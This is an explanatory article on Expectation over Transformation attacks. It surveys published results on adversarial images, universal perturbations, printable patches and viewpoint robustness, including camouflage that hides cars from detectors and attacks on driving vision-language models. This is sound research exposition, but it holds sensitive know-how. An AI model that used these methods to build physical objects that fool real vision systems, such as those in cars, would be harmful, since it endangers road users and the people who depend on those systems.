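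Random draws remove this opportunity. A zoom of 2.137 may come up only once, so a pixel change that helps only at that zoom is reinforced by a single small step. Later steps, made for other zooms, move the same pixel in unrelated directions. Changes that help over a broad range of zooms build up, because many steps move the pixels the same way. The underlying problem is called overfitting. A network trained repeatedly on a few photographs may learn little beyond them, and the usual remedy is fresh examples.

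The attacker could instead close the gaps with a finer grid of fixed zooms. The ordinary desktop-computer cat stopped fooling the classifier at a zoom of 1.002. If each fixed zoom covered only 0.2% on either side, the range from 1x to 5x would need about 400 zooms. A zoom of 1.002 moves the pixels at the edge about as far as a turn of 0.115 degrees does, so rotations between −22.5 and 22.5 degrees would need about 200 angles. Combining every zoom with every angle gives about 80,000 views, not counting shifts. The real tolerance is probably wider, but the number of views would still multiply with each new kind of transformation. With random draws, the amount of computation per step depends on n, however many kinds of transformation T combines.

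In the OpenAI post, Athalye reports that a cat picture he had optimised over random rescalings was adversarial at all the zooms he wanted. One picture can show that the method works, but not how often. Optimising over random rescalings also doesn't guarantee success at every zoom in the range, because failure in a narrow band would hardly lower the average. He used new random transformations to test the cat picture that was also adversarial under rotations and shifts. Such a test can detect an image that works only in the views used for optimisation, but it could still miss a narrow range of views where the image fails.

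### A penalty in place of the budget

The 2018 version drops the fixed limit on each pixel value. Instead, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues subtract a penalty for visible change:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the alteration small relative to fooling the classifier in many views. Raising λ makes the alteration fainter and harder for people to notice, but the attack then probably works in fewer views.

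LAB describes a colour with three numbers, for its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that equal distances look roughly equally different to a person. Red, green and blue values lack this property, so a change of ten levels may be obvious in one colour and hard to see in another, even though both changes count equally against a budget of ε.

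The formula compares the transformed images, t(x′) and t(x), because only those reach the classifier and any onlooker. If T often zooms in on the middle, for example, an alteration near the edge is missing from many views and adds little to the penalty. Comparing transformed images matters more for a solid object, because x is then a flat sheet of colours that wraps around the object, and nobody sees it flat.

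The penalty also makes the calculation easier than a limit on the average LAB distance over all views would. With such a limit, the attacker would have to search for the nearest permitted picture after every step, whereas he can return to a per-pixel budget by checking each value by itself. He can estimate the penalty from the views he has already drawn. The workshop version squares the distance, which penalises large differences more heavily relative to small ones.

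The drawback is that the attacker no longer knows in advance how much the picture will change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues say that many of their altered images look the same as the originals, and that others are noticeably different but a person can still identify the object. Their results therefore don't show how often the attack succeeds within a given ε.

### A test on 1,000 photographs

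To measure how often EOT works, the group took the first 1,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, a collection that researchers keep apart for testing. They chose a random target label for each photograph and made one altered image with EOT, using the same λ throughout. They then tested every image on 1,000 random transformations from the distribution they had used to make it. These were the ranges:

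| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Brightness added to or subtracted from every pixel | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of random noise | 0 to 0.1 |
| Shift | Any that keeps the picture within the frame |

Each value was drawn uniformly, so a rotation of 20 degrees was as likely as one of 2 degrees. The zoom range was much narrower than 1x to 5x, but all five kinds of transformation were applied together.

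On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 amounts to about 25 brightness levels. It affects the score less than its size suggests because random changes mostly cancel. In the made-up classifier with 1,000 pixels, where the attack raised the score by 10, noise of 0.1 per pixel would typically move the score up or down by only about 3. With more pixels, the noise would matter even less, because the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the noise's effect grows only with the square root of that number.

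On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views, the correct label in 0.9%, and other wrong labels in the remaining 2.7%. Under the same transformations, it gave the unaltered photographs the correct label in 70.0% of views and the target label in 0.01%. The group puts Inception v3's usual accuracy on ImageNet at 78.0%, so the transformations alone seem to lower its accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

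The workshop version also reports that the least successful of the 1,000 images produced its target label in 80.1% of views, and that none produced the correct label in more than 18.2%. Each image was tested in 1,000 views, so chance should shift its score by only about a percentage point, and none of the images behind the high average was an outright failure. These results are much stronger evidence than a single cat image, at least for this network and these ranges.

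Adversariality also varied far less between altered images (standard deviation 4.4 points) than the share of correct views varied between unaltered photographs (36.4 points). The classifier recognised some photographs in every view and others in none, whereas the attacker had optimised each altered image for these transformations.

A few sample images in the workshop version give a sense of the spread:

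| Original and target | Probability of the correct label in four views of the original | Probability of the target in four views of the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, altered towards "jacamar" (a tropical bird) | 97%, 99%, 19%, 95% | 91%, 96%, 83%, 97% |
| Speedboat, altered towards "crossword puzzle" | 14%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 91%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Tiger cat, altered towards "tiger" | 85%, 91%, 69%, 96% | 54%, 84%, 22%, 79% |

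The classifier hardly recognised the original speedboat, but was almost certain that the altered version was a "crossword puzzle". The attack was weakest on the tiger cat, where "tiger cat" became the top label again in one view, at 59%. A single image is too little to show that similar-looking targets are harder, though one might have expected them to be the easiest.

### More views and better gradients

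Researchers still use the 2017 objective, and most later work changes how the attacker estimates the gradient or which views to draw. The simplest improvement is to draw more views per step. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence that responds randomly, compares attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered the share of pictures the classifier still labelled correctly by 5.82 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

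Adding draws brings diminishing returns at small perturbation budgets. At 1/255, going from 10 draws to 20 added only 1.06 of those points, but at 8/255 it added 6.34. A failed attack with five draws per step may therefore show only that the attacker used too few draws. Since 20 draws take four times as much computation as 5, the strength of an EOT attack depends partly on how much computation the attacker is willing to use.

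How an attack uses its random draws can matter more than how many it takes. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a classifier that applies random transformations to its input. On Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten labels, a standard EOT attack left 70.79% of pictures correctly labelled. Their attack, which used a different loss function and optimiser, left only 6.34%. They explain the improvement by the variance of the gradients, which is how much the gradient estimate varies from one random draw to the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, the percentage correctly labelled fell only from 33.83% to 29.91%, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

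They also tested different ways of carrying the gradient back through the transformation. The classifier still labelled 26.06% of the pictures correctly after an EOT attack with exact gradients. Some attackers instead train a small network to imitate each transformation and use that network's gradients, but this attack left 65.28% correctly labelled. Treating the transformation as if it did nothing in this step worked better, leaving 41.25%. One likely reason is that each output pixel of the small network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping can move a pixel much farther across a 224-pixel image.

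### Views that conflict

Averaging loses information when the views conflict. If the gradients in the two-pixel example had been (3, −1) and (−3, 1), their average would have been zero and the attacker would have had no direction to move in. Drawing one view more often than another can also skew the average. If a step draws the first view of the original example three times and the second view once, the average is (2.5, −0.25), so the attacker lowers the second pixel again and makes the second view worse.

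*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method optimises a paint pattern that hides a car from an object detector. At each step, the method ranks the views by loss, starting with those in which the detector still finds the car most easily. It takes each view's gradient in that order, subtracts any part that points along or directly against the earlier gradients, and averages the results.

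In the example with the repeated view, suppose the repeated view ranks first. The gradients of its two duplicates shrink to zero, and the other view's gradient changes from (1, 2) to (0.7, 2.1). The average gradient is now (0.925, 0.275), so the attacker raises both pixels, which improves the attack in both views.

This procedure does not remove a real conflict between views. If two views have gradients of (3, −1) and (−3, 1), nothing remains of whichever is ranked second, and the attacker follows the first. In general, a small enough step in the combined direction is certain to help only the top-ranked view. That priority is often sensible, because the top rank goes to the view where the attack is weakest.

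Liang and colleagues also noticed that a distant car covers few pixels, so a distant view gives gradients for only scattered points of the pattern. They copy each gradient to nearby points that received none. In simulation they measured the detector's average precision, a score that falls as it misses more cars or reports more false ones. The unpainted car scored 90.17, and a pattern made without copying gradients or removing the overlap between them lowered the score to 11.75. Removing the overlap alone lowered it to 8.63, copying alone to 3.45, and both together to 2.16. Copying gradients therefore helped more than removing the overlap.

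### Which views to draw

The attacker can also change T. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked models that answer questions about traffic scenes in words. They first sampled camera angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees equally often, but the attack often failed at 22.5 degrees. They then sampled that angle three times as often as each of the others. They also cropped and enlarged the views to vary the car's apparent size, because the attack was weaker at 10 metres than at 5.

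An attacker can legitimately reweight views this way, but doing so complicates reporting the results. Anyone who keeps adjusting T toward the difficult views should measure success on a distribution fixed beforehand, because an average over the adjusted T covers a different mix of views.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how wide T has to be. They attacked classifiers with adversarial patches, printable patterns that an attacker sticks onto an object, and inserted each patch into 3D reconstructions of real scenes. In the main experiments they rendered 2,457 views per scene, varying the camera's position, direction and zoom. Without EOT, the patches worked in almost no views beyond the one they were made for. Weak random transformations helped slightly, and strong ones greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked. Very strong ones brought no consistent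 further improvement.

Patches optimised only for geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches optimised for all the transformations, though combining them all did help at varying distances. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression failed at most distances and angles. Robustness to poor image quality apparently doesn't carry over to camera movement, so an attacker who expects the camera to move has to include movement in T. These results come from rendered scenes, but when Yuan and Zhang compared their renderings with photographs of seven real scenes, the overall success rates were close, at 45.96% and 45.26%.

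### The average view or the worst one

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that a high average can hide combinations of angle, distance and lighting in which the attack fails badly, so a small change in conditions may make it fail. They search for the worst combinations during optimisation and concentrate on improving those. By this standard, the image with a probability of 0.6 in all ten views is better than the one with 0.99 in nine and 0.01 in the tenth, even though the second has the better average log-probability.

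They report that their car camouflage lowers a detector's average precision by 6.56% more than the best competing method in simulation, and by 6.12% more in physical tests. Their system also includes a more realistic model of surfaces and lighting, so these figures don't show how much the new objective contributed.

How much the worst view matters depends on how the car uses the classifier's output. A car that brakes as soon as one frame shows a stop sign would defeat an attack that fails in even one view. If the car instead took a majority vote over recent frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, a single failed view would not stop the attack, so an attacker would gain little by improving the worst view once most of the others succeed.

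## What "regardless of angle or zoom" does and does not mean

EOT maximises an average, so the image it produces has a high success rate over many views but is not guaranteed to work in every one. "Regardless of angle or zoom" loosely means that the image's adversariality, its success rate over random views from the distribution T, is close to 100%. A full statement of the claim also includes the classifier, the target label and T, because changing any of them may change the rate.

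The rate can change even if the range of views stays the same. Suppose an image gets its target label in 99% of views at zooms up to 1.3, and in 80% of views at higher zooms. If the zooms are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.4, four-fifths of the views are below 1.3 and the adversariality is 95.2%. If a camera instead spends half its time above 1.3, the adversariality is 89.5%.

### Most views, every view and views outside the range

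An image with an adversariality of 96%, roughly the average for the 1,000 photographs in the EOT test, fails in 4 views out of 100. That percentage doesn't show where the failures are. They may be scattered, in which case a slight movement of the camera brings the target label back, or they may fill a band. If only the angle mattered, an image that failed at every angle from 10 to 11.8 degrees would still score 96% over the range from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees, but the attack would fail for as long as the camera stayed in that band.

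A claim that an adversarial image succeeds in every view is false if it fails in even one. Papers on these images sometimes use wording that implies success in every view when their results show success only in most. In a caption, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe their 3D-printed turtle as altered to be labelled a rifle "at every viewpoint", but they report that the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

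Testing cannot prove that an image fools the classifier in every view, because a range of angles contains infinitely many. A proof would have to cover the whole range at once. Some defenders compute certified guarantees that cover a whole range of small changes to an image, but EOT provides no such guarantee for angles or zoom levels.

A high adversariality is also no evidence about views outside T. The group tested zooms from 0.9 to 1.4, so the 96.4% average does not cover a zoom of 3 or a picture turned on its side. They say that EOT gives no guarantees outside the chosen distribution. For real objects, they could only approximate the conditions a camera would meet, but they found that the approximation worked well in practice.

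### What 1,000 successful views can show

An image that gets its target label in all of 1,000 random views can still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent views is (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.3%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/n after n trials without a failure, so 100 views give a looser bound of about 3%.

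The bound covers new views drawn independently from the same distribution. It doesn't cover consecutive video frames, which aren't independent because neighbouring frames show almost the same view.

An attack with a failure rate below 0.3% can also fail throughout a whole region of views. For example, the views in which the zoom, the rotation and the brightness are all in the top tenth of their ranges make up a thousandth of all views (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An image that failed in exactly these views would still have about a 37% chance of passing a test on 1,000 random views without a failure. A deliberate search is therefore a better way to find the worst view than random sampling.

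### Turning a picture and walking round a cat

In the test on 1,000 photographs, rotation means turning a flat picture in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Everything in the picture stays visible except the parts cropped at the edges.

From 60 degrees off centre, a printed picture looks half as wide as it does from straight in front, while its height hardly changes, and its nearer edge looks taller than its farther one. None of the five transformations in that test squeezes a picture in only one direction, so an image could pass the test and still fail to fool a classifier when the print is photographed from the side.

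Walking around a real cat changes the view even more. The face disappears and the flank appears, and no operation on the pixels of one photograph can reveal a flank it didn't capture. To make a solid object fool a classifier from all sides, an attacker has to alter the object's whole surface.

Networks also handle the two kinds of rotation differently. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by two of the team. In that work, networks trained on rotated pictures coped well with rotation in the plane but still made many errors when an object turned in depth.

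### The price of a wider range

The two-pixel example shows why a wider distribution of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Making the perturbation work for both views halved the attacker's gain in the first, so he would need a perturbation twice as large to recover that gain.

If the image has to succeed in every view, adding views can't shrink the smallest sufficient perturbation, because each added view can only rule out candidates. This doesn't always hold when success is averaged over views, because an attacker can raise the average by adding easy views to T without changing the image.

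The EOT results give a rough idea of how much more an image must change to work over a wider range of angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues measured the average colour difference per pixel between original and altered versions. It was about 100 times larger for simulated solid objects, which could face the camera at any angle, than for flat photographs turned by at most 22.5 degrees. Even so, the attack succeeded less often on the solid objects. The difference is too large to ignore, but the wider range of angles may not explain all of it, because the group set the penalty for visible change differently in the two experiments and a surface texture is not a photograph.

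Some distributions of transformations are too wide for an attack to succeed with any budget. The group's example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. The resulting view doesn't depend on x′, so the attacker can't change how often the classifier outputs the target label, and the average gradient is zero. Shrinking a picture to a few pixels or photographing it in near darkness comes close to this limit. A person couldn't recognise the cat in such views either. In practice, "regardless of angle or zoom" therefore excludes views in which little of the picture survives.

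### When the alteration stops being small

If attackers widen T, people may be able to see the change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues still count the image as an adversarial example if the change stays within a set limit and a person can clearly identify the original object.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, treat the small size of perturbations as a convention of this research field. Earlier attacks on spam filters could rewrite every character of an email, whereas newer work would allow changes to perhaps a few. They argue that the size of the change makes no difference for security, because the machine can't distinguish a large perturbation from a small one. That seems right for a system that nobody supervises. Where people also look at the object, they may remove it if the pattern is conspicuous, so visibility matters to the attacker.

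The pixel budget is also a poor measure of visibility because it rules out some changes that people wouldn't notice. Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted by one pixel, but wherever a black region borders a white one, the shift changes some pixel values by the full range, which is twenty times a budget of 0.05. That shift can be enough to cause an error.

### Errors from small turns and shifts alone

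In EOT, the attacker chooses the image x′ and the view is random. An attacker could instead leave the image x unchanged and choose the view t in which the classifier does worst. This attack needs only one view that fools the classifier, whereas an EOT image has to fool it in most views.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how often a picture has at least one view that a classifier mislabels. They rotated unaltered pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. On ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 views of each picture. The last column below gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly in every view tested.

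| Pictures | Unmoved | One random view | Worst of 10 random views | Worst view on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |

On ImageNet, accuracy in the worst view is half the accuracy in a random one, so average accuracy can be a poor guide to the worst case. The loss did not come from pushing parts of the picture out of the frame. When the group put the pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, accuracy on the grid was even lower, at 15.4%.

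The failures cluster in certain photographs. The classifier labelled 47.8% of photographs correctly in all ten random views. If every photograph had the same 63.4% chance of a correct label in each view, independently of the other views, only about 1% would have passed all ten. For a given photograph, though, the errors occur in separate ranges of angles, so the classifier may be wrong at one angle, right a few degrees on and then wrong again.

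This patchiness makes gradients much less useful for finding bad views than for choosing pixels. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 gradient steps to find bad angles and shifts on ImageNet, accuracy fell only to 63.1%, about the same as with a single random view. Finding the worst view of an EOT image probably also requires a grid or a large sample of views.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

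Rotating a flat image of a bus can't show its underside. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, and rendered them against plain grey. Inception v3 labelled 83.2% of the renderings correctly in common views, so the objects were realistic enough for it to recognise. The group then rendered each object at random rotations, positions and distances, and the network labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses.

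That figure covers views a driver would rarely see, including upside-down buses and objects far from the camera. The network did much better on near objects than on distant ones. Alcorn and colleagues describe labelling an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

Their test of small changes is more troubling. They started from random poses that the network classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time, trying 100 random values. In the typical case, the smallest change that caused an error was a turn of 10.3 degrees about the vertical axis, a forward or backward tip of 8.0 degrees, or a sideways tilt of 9.2 degrees. A sideways shift of two pixels was also enough. Because the values were random, smaller changes may have worked too.

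Pose alone can also produce a chosen label, up to a point. The group took the 50 most common wrong labels for each object and searched for poses that would produce them, whereas EOT's targets were random. They estimated gradients by nudging the object slightly, and reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts for the median pair of object and label. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts this kind of search as a white-box attack, but places it on the border with ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs.

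### Newer models and viewpoint

Later models differ widely in how well they recognize objects in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues showed people and models 51 objects, both upright and rotated into unusual poses, and asked them to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited time were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones. Among models that take both images and text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The group had chosen nearly half the rotated images because another network misread them, which makes the test harder for networks than random poses would be. All these models are now old, but the Gemini result suggests that even in 2024 a model could largely avoid such errors.

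Results are worse when researchers deliberately search for difficult poses. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from one photograph, rebuild the object in 3D with generative models, and look for rotations, shifts and changes of size that lower its match with the correct label. They report that performance fell by 65% to 80% for OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, and by nearly half for GPT-4o on describing pictures and answering questions about them. Flaws in the generated views can also cause errors. To limit this, the researchers penalised unnatural images, and they reproduced some of the poses with real objects.

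Some viewpoint errors are caused by the view itself rather than by a flaw in the model. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for views in which a slight camera movement greatly changes a model's internal description of an object. They separated unusual views from "accidental" ones that hide the object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on. In a collection of real videos, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, correctly labelled 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unusual views and 48.4% of accidental ones. The nine models they compared agreed fairly well on which views were accidental but hardly at all on which were unusual, so a pose that causes errors in one model may not cause them in another.

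*Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that a shift of even a few pixels can drastically change the output of DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of images. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), its successor DINOv3 was among the models most robust to changes in viewpoint, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme viewpoints.

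Online services shrink large images before the model receives them, which can cause errors (Vohra and Xu, 2026, *Know When to Zoom*). Across seven models, the smallest text that a model read correctly half the time was 6 pixels or less on a small image, but Vohra and Xu predict 10 to 13 pixels on a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels. For an attacker, this shrinking is one more transformation to include in T.

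Several tests from 2026 require models to reason about viewpoint, which is harder than naming an object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open models. They could usually tell whether an object had turned (84.2%), but scored 37.1% and 39.2% on two questions about how far it had turned. Guessing gives 33.3% on those questions, and people scored about 90%. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found models close to chance at judging whether one written character was a rotated copy of another, mainly because they kept answering "no". In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most models got considerably worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the camera's viewpoint changed. These results don't show that a current model would mislabel a turned cat, because a model can label two pictures of a cat correctly without knowing the angle between them.

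### Testing the original in the same views

Classifiers make mistakes on unaltered pictures, so an attack's success rate means little without a test of the originals in the same views. If a classifier recognises one photograph in every view and another in none, an "attack" that changed nothing would produce errors in half the views. The classifier's accuracy varied similarly across EOT's test photographs.

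Counting only the target label removes most of the problem, because the classifier almost never gave that label to the unaltered photographs. The published averages also rule out the possibility that the attack worked mainly in views the classifier would have misread anyway. The classifier gave the altered images the target label in 96.4% of views, and it misread the originals in 30.0%. Even if the attack succeeded in all of those misread views, the other 66.4 percentage points must come from the 70.0% of views in which the classifier read the original correctly. The attack therefore succeeded in at least about 95% of the views that the classifier would have got right.

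This comparison matters more for untargeted attacks and for attacks on weak detectors, such as the one in the Illinois experiment that found only 28% of the unaltered stop signs from 1.5 metres. The results alone don't show whether the pose or the pixels caused an error. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the two losses of accuracy were roughly additive. Networks trained to resist pixel perturbations were no better at coping with rotation.

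The comparison also weakens a well-known result about strange poses. Alcorn and colleagues found that 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet, an older network. But AlexNet already misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so almost any pose would have fooled it. The wrong labels are better evidence of a shared weakness. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, far more often than random choices from a thousand labels would match.

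## One altered image in many views, and one alteration on many images

An attack said to work on "a whole set of images" may fool a classifier on many views of one altered picture, as with OpenAI's cat, or on many different photographs that carry the same perturbation. The phrase can also refer to a single altered picture that many models misclassify.

One formula covers all three. With x for the original picture, δ for the perturbation, t for the transformation and f for the model, the attacker looks for the δ within his budget that solves this:

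maximise E[log P_f(target | t(x + δ))]

EOT keeps the picture and the model fixed and averages over random transformations. An attacker who wants one perturbation for many photographs averages over photographs instead. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist. To fool many models with one picture, the attacker averages over models, or makes the picture for one model and hopes it works on others. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered picture that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all described as a dog rather than a panda.

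An attacker can also vary two of these things, or all three. Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a sticker that makes classifiers report a toaster in many different scenes (*Adversarial Patch*, 2017). Liu, Wang and colleagues optimised the surface pattern of one object over many views and against several object detectors (*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, 2026). Yang, Liu and colleagues made a small patterned ball that causes robots to fail at a range of tasks (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

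| Views | Pictures or scenes | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | One | One | OpenAI's desktop-computer cat |
| One | Many | One | A universal perturbation, on the network it was made for |
| One | One | Many | The panda that three commercial models called a dog |
| Many | Many | One | Brown and colleagues' patch, made for a single classifier |
| Many | One | Many | Liu and colleagues' surface pattern |
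| One | Many | Many | A universal perturbation made for one network and tried on others |
| Many | Many | Many | Yang and colleagues' ball, or a patch made for five classifiers |

An alteration may also work on things that the attacker never averaged over, but only a test can show this. Yang and colleagues optimised their ball over random rotations and sizes, 13 tasks and two robot-control models. The ball lowered average success rates by 31% to 40% on those same two models, which doesn't show that it would disturb a third.

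### One perturbation for many photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation gradually, from a set of 10,000 training photographs. They start with no perturbation and take the photographs one at a time:

1. Add the current perturbation to the photograph and run the network.
2. If the label has already changed, go on to the next photograph.
3. If not, find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, and add it to the perturbation.
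4. Bring the perturbation back within the budget.

The attack goes through the set of photographs repeatedly until the perturbation changes the labels of a large enough share of them. It has no target label.

Several passes are necessary because a change made for one photograph can undo the effect on another. Suppose the perturbation has only two pixels. Photograph A changes label if the first pixel rises by at least 4, and photograph B if the second pixel rises by at least 3 more than the first. The smallest perturbation that works for A is (4, 0). The smallest correction for B then lowers the first pixel by 3.5 and raises the second by 3.5, which gives (0.5, 3.5) and no longer changes A's label. A second pass ends at (2.25, 5.25), and further passes approach (4, 7), which works for both photographs.

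They allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, slightly less than the limit of about 13 for the oil-filter cat. They then added each perturbation to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, none of which they had used to compute it. The table shows the share of photographs whose label changed, first on the network they had computed the perturbation for and then on five others.

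| Network the perturbation was made for | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

These shares are within two percentage points of those on the training photographs, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. Using far fewer photographs weakens the effect, but a perturbation made from only 500, one for every two ImageNet labels, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation set.

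The measure favors the attacker because it counts any change of label, even from a wrong label to the right one. The attacker also has little control over the new label. GoogLeNet gave most of the altered photographs one of a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen. OpenAI achieved the harder task of keeping one label chosen in advance, but only for one photograph of a cat.

A perturbation's success on the network it was made for is also a poor guide to its success on others. The perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the least successful on their own networks, but only they changed more than half the labels on every other network. An attacker who doesn't know which network is in use would do better with one of these than with the VGG-F perturbation.

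### Why generality over pictures does not bring generality over views

In preliminary experiments, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that universal perturbations, like ordinary perturbations made for a single image, are "not inherently robust to transformation". They give no figures to show how quickly the effect fades. The finding is as one would expect, though. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues construct a universal perturbation, they add it to every photograph in exactly the same position, so their method doesn't require the pattern to work when shifted or enlarged.

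A universal perturbation should still work if the scene shifts while the perturbation stays fixed to the frame, as it would if someone could print it on the camera's lens. The network then receives another photograph with the perturbation in its usual place. But if the perturbation moves with the scene, as it does when someone zooms into an altered picture, its positive and negative values no longer line up with the network's weights.

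There is also no reason to expect a perturbation that works across many views of one image to work on other images. EOT fits its perturbation to one photograph, and the same pixel changes may have no particular effect when added to a picture of a dog. An attacker who wants both kinds of generality should average over pictures as well as transformations.

### The adversarial patch

Brown and colleagues did this with a patch, which replaces part of the picture instead of slightly changing all of it. Their objective extends EOT:

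maximise E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here p is the patch and A is the operation that pastes it into a picture. At each step the program randomly picks a photograph x, a position l and a transformation t, which rescales and rotates the patch. The patch therefore has to work wherever it is placed and whatever else is in the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" describes a patch made jointly for five ImageNet classifiers, among them Inception v3 and VGG-16, to make them label photographs as a toaster. Another patch was made for four of the classifiers and tested on the fifth. An ordinary picture of a toaster served as a comparison. Each size of patch was tested on 400 photographs, at random positions. The patch made for four classifiers had to be fairly large to fool the fifth reliably, but all the patches were far more effective than the picture of a toaster.

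The patch also worked as a printed sticker. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues had made the sticker to fool five classifiers, including VGG-16. A phone app that they had not used in making the patch was harder to fool, and the patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. They also advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, so "any angle" would be an overstatement here too.

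The tradeoff for this generality is that anyone can see the patch. Brown and colleagues set no limit on how much its pixels may change, so the budget ε does not apply. Placing a sticker on a table is much easier than changing every pixel that a camera records, but a person who sees the sticker can remove it. Brown and colleagues argue that many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and that people who do notice the patch may take it for art. They also disguised patches with a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and report that these kept much of their effectiveness.

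The patch also depends on how ImageNet classifiers work. They give one label to the whole picture, even if it contains several objects, so Brown and colleagues think training teaches them to pick out the most salient one. The patch is more salient to the network than any real object. An object detector, which reports each object separately, would in their view find a "toaster" where the sticker lies and still report the other objects, including the banana. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker needs a different objective.

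### Eyeglass frames and a fixed set of photographs

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues made eyeglass frames with a printed pattern that caused a face-recognition system to mistake the wearer for somebody else. As Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the attacker collects a set of photographs and looks for the one pattern that gives the lowest average loss over the set. The average covers a narrow range of pictures, because the photographs show a face only from the front. Brown and colleagues add that the frames were made to fit one particular attacker's face.

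EOT computes new views at every step, whereas Sharif and colleagues reused a fixed set of photographs. Real photographs have the advantage of containing lighting and camera effects that a simulated transformation may miss, but a fixed set carries the same risk of overfitting as the five fixed zooms. The seriousness of that risk depends on how much the photographs vary.

### One picture for many models

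An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model it was not made for. Transfer matters most in a black-box attack, in which the attacker can't compute the target model's gradients. He makes the image with a surrogate, a model that he can download, and hopes that it also fools the target.

How often an image made to fool one model also fools another depends on the pair of models. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, altered ImageNet photographs by up to 15 brightness levels and counted any wrong label as a success. Pictures made for one VGG network fooled a closely related one about 91% of the time. The rate can also differ greatly by direction. Pictures made for DenseNet-121 in five steps fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but in the opposite direction the rate was only 15.9%. Wu and colleagues also found that pictures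 made for larger networks tend to transfer less well, and could not fully explain why.

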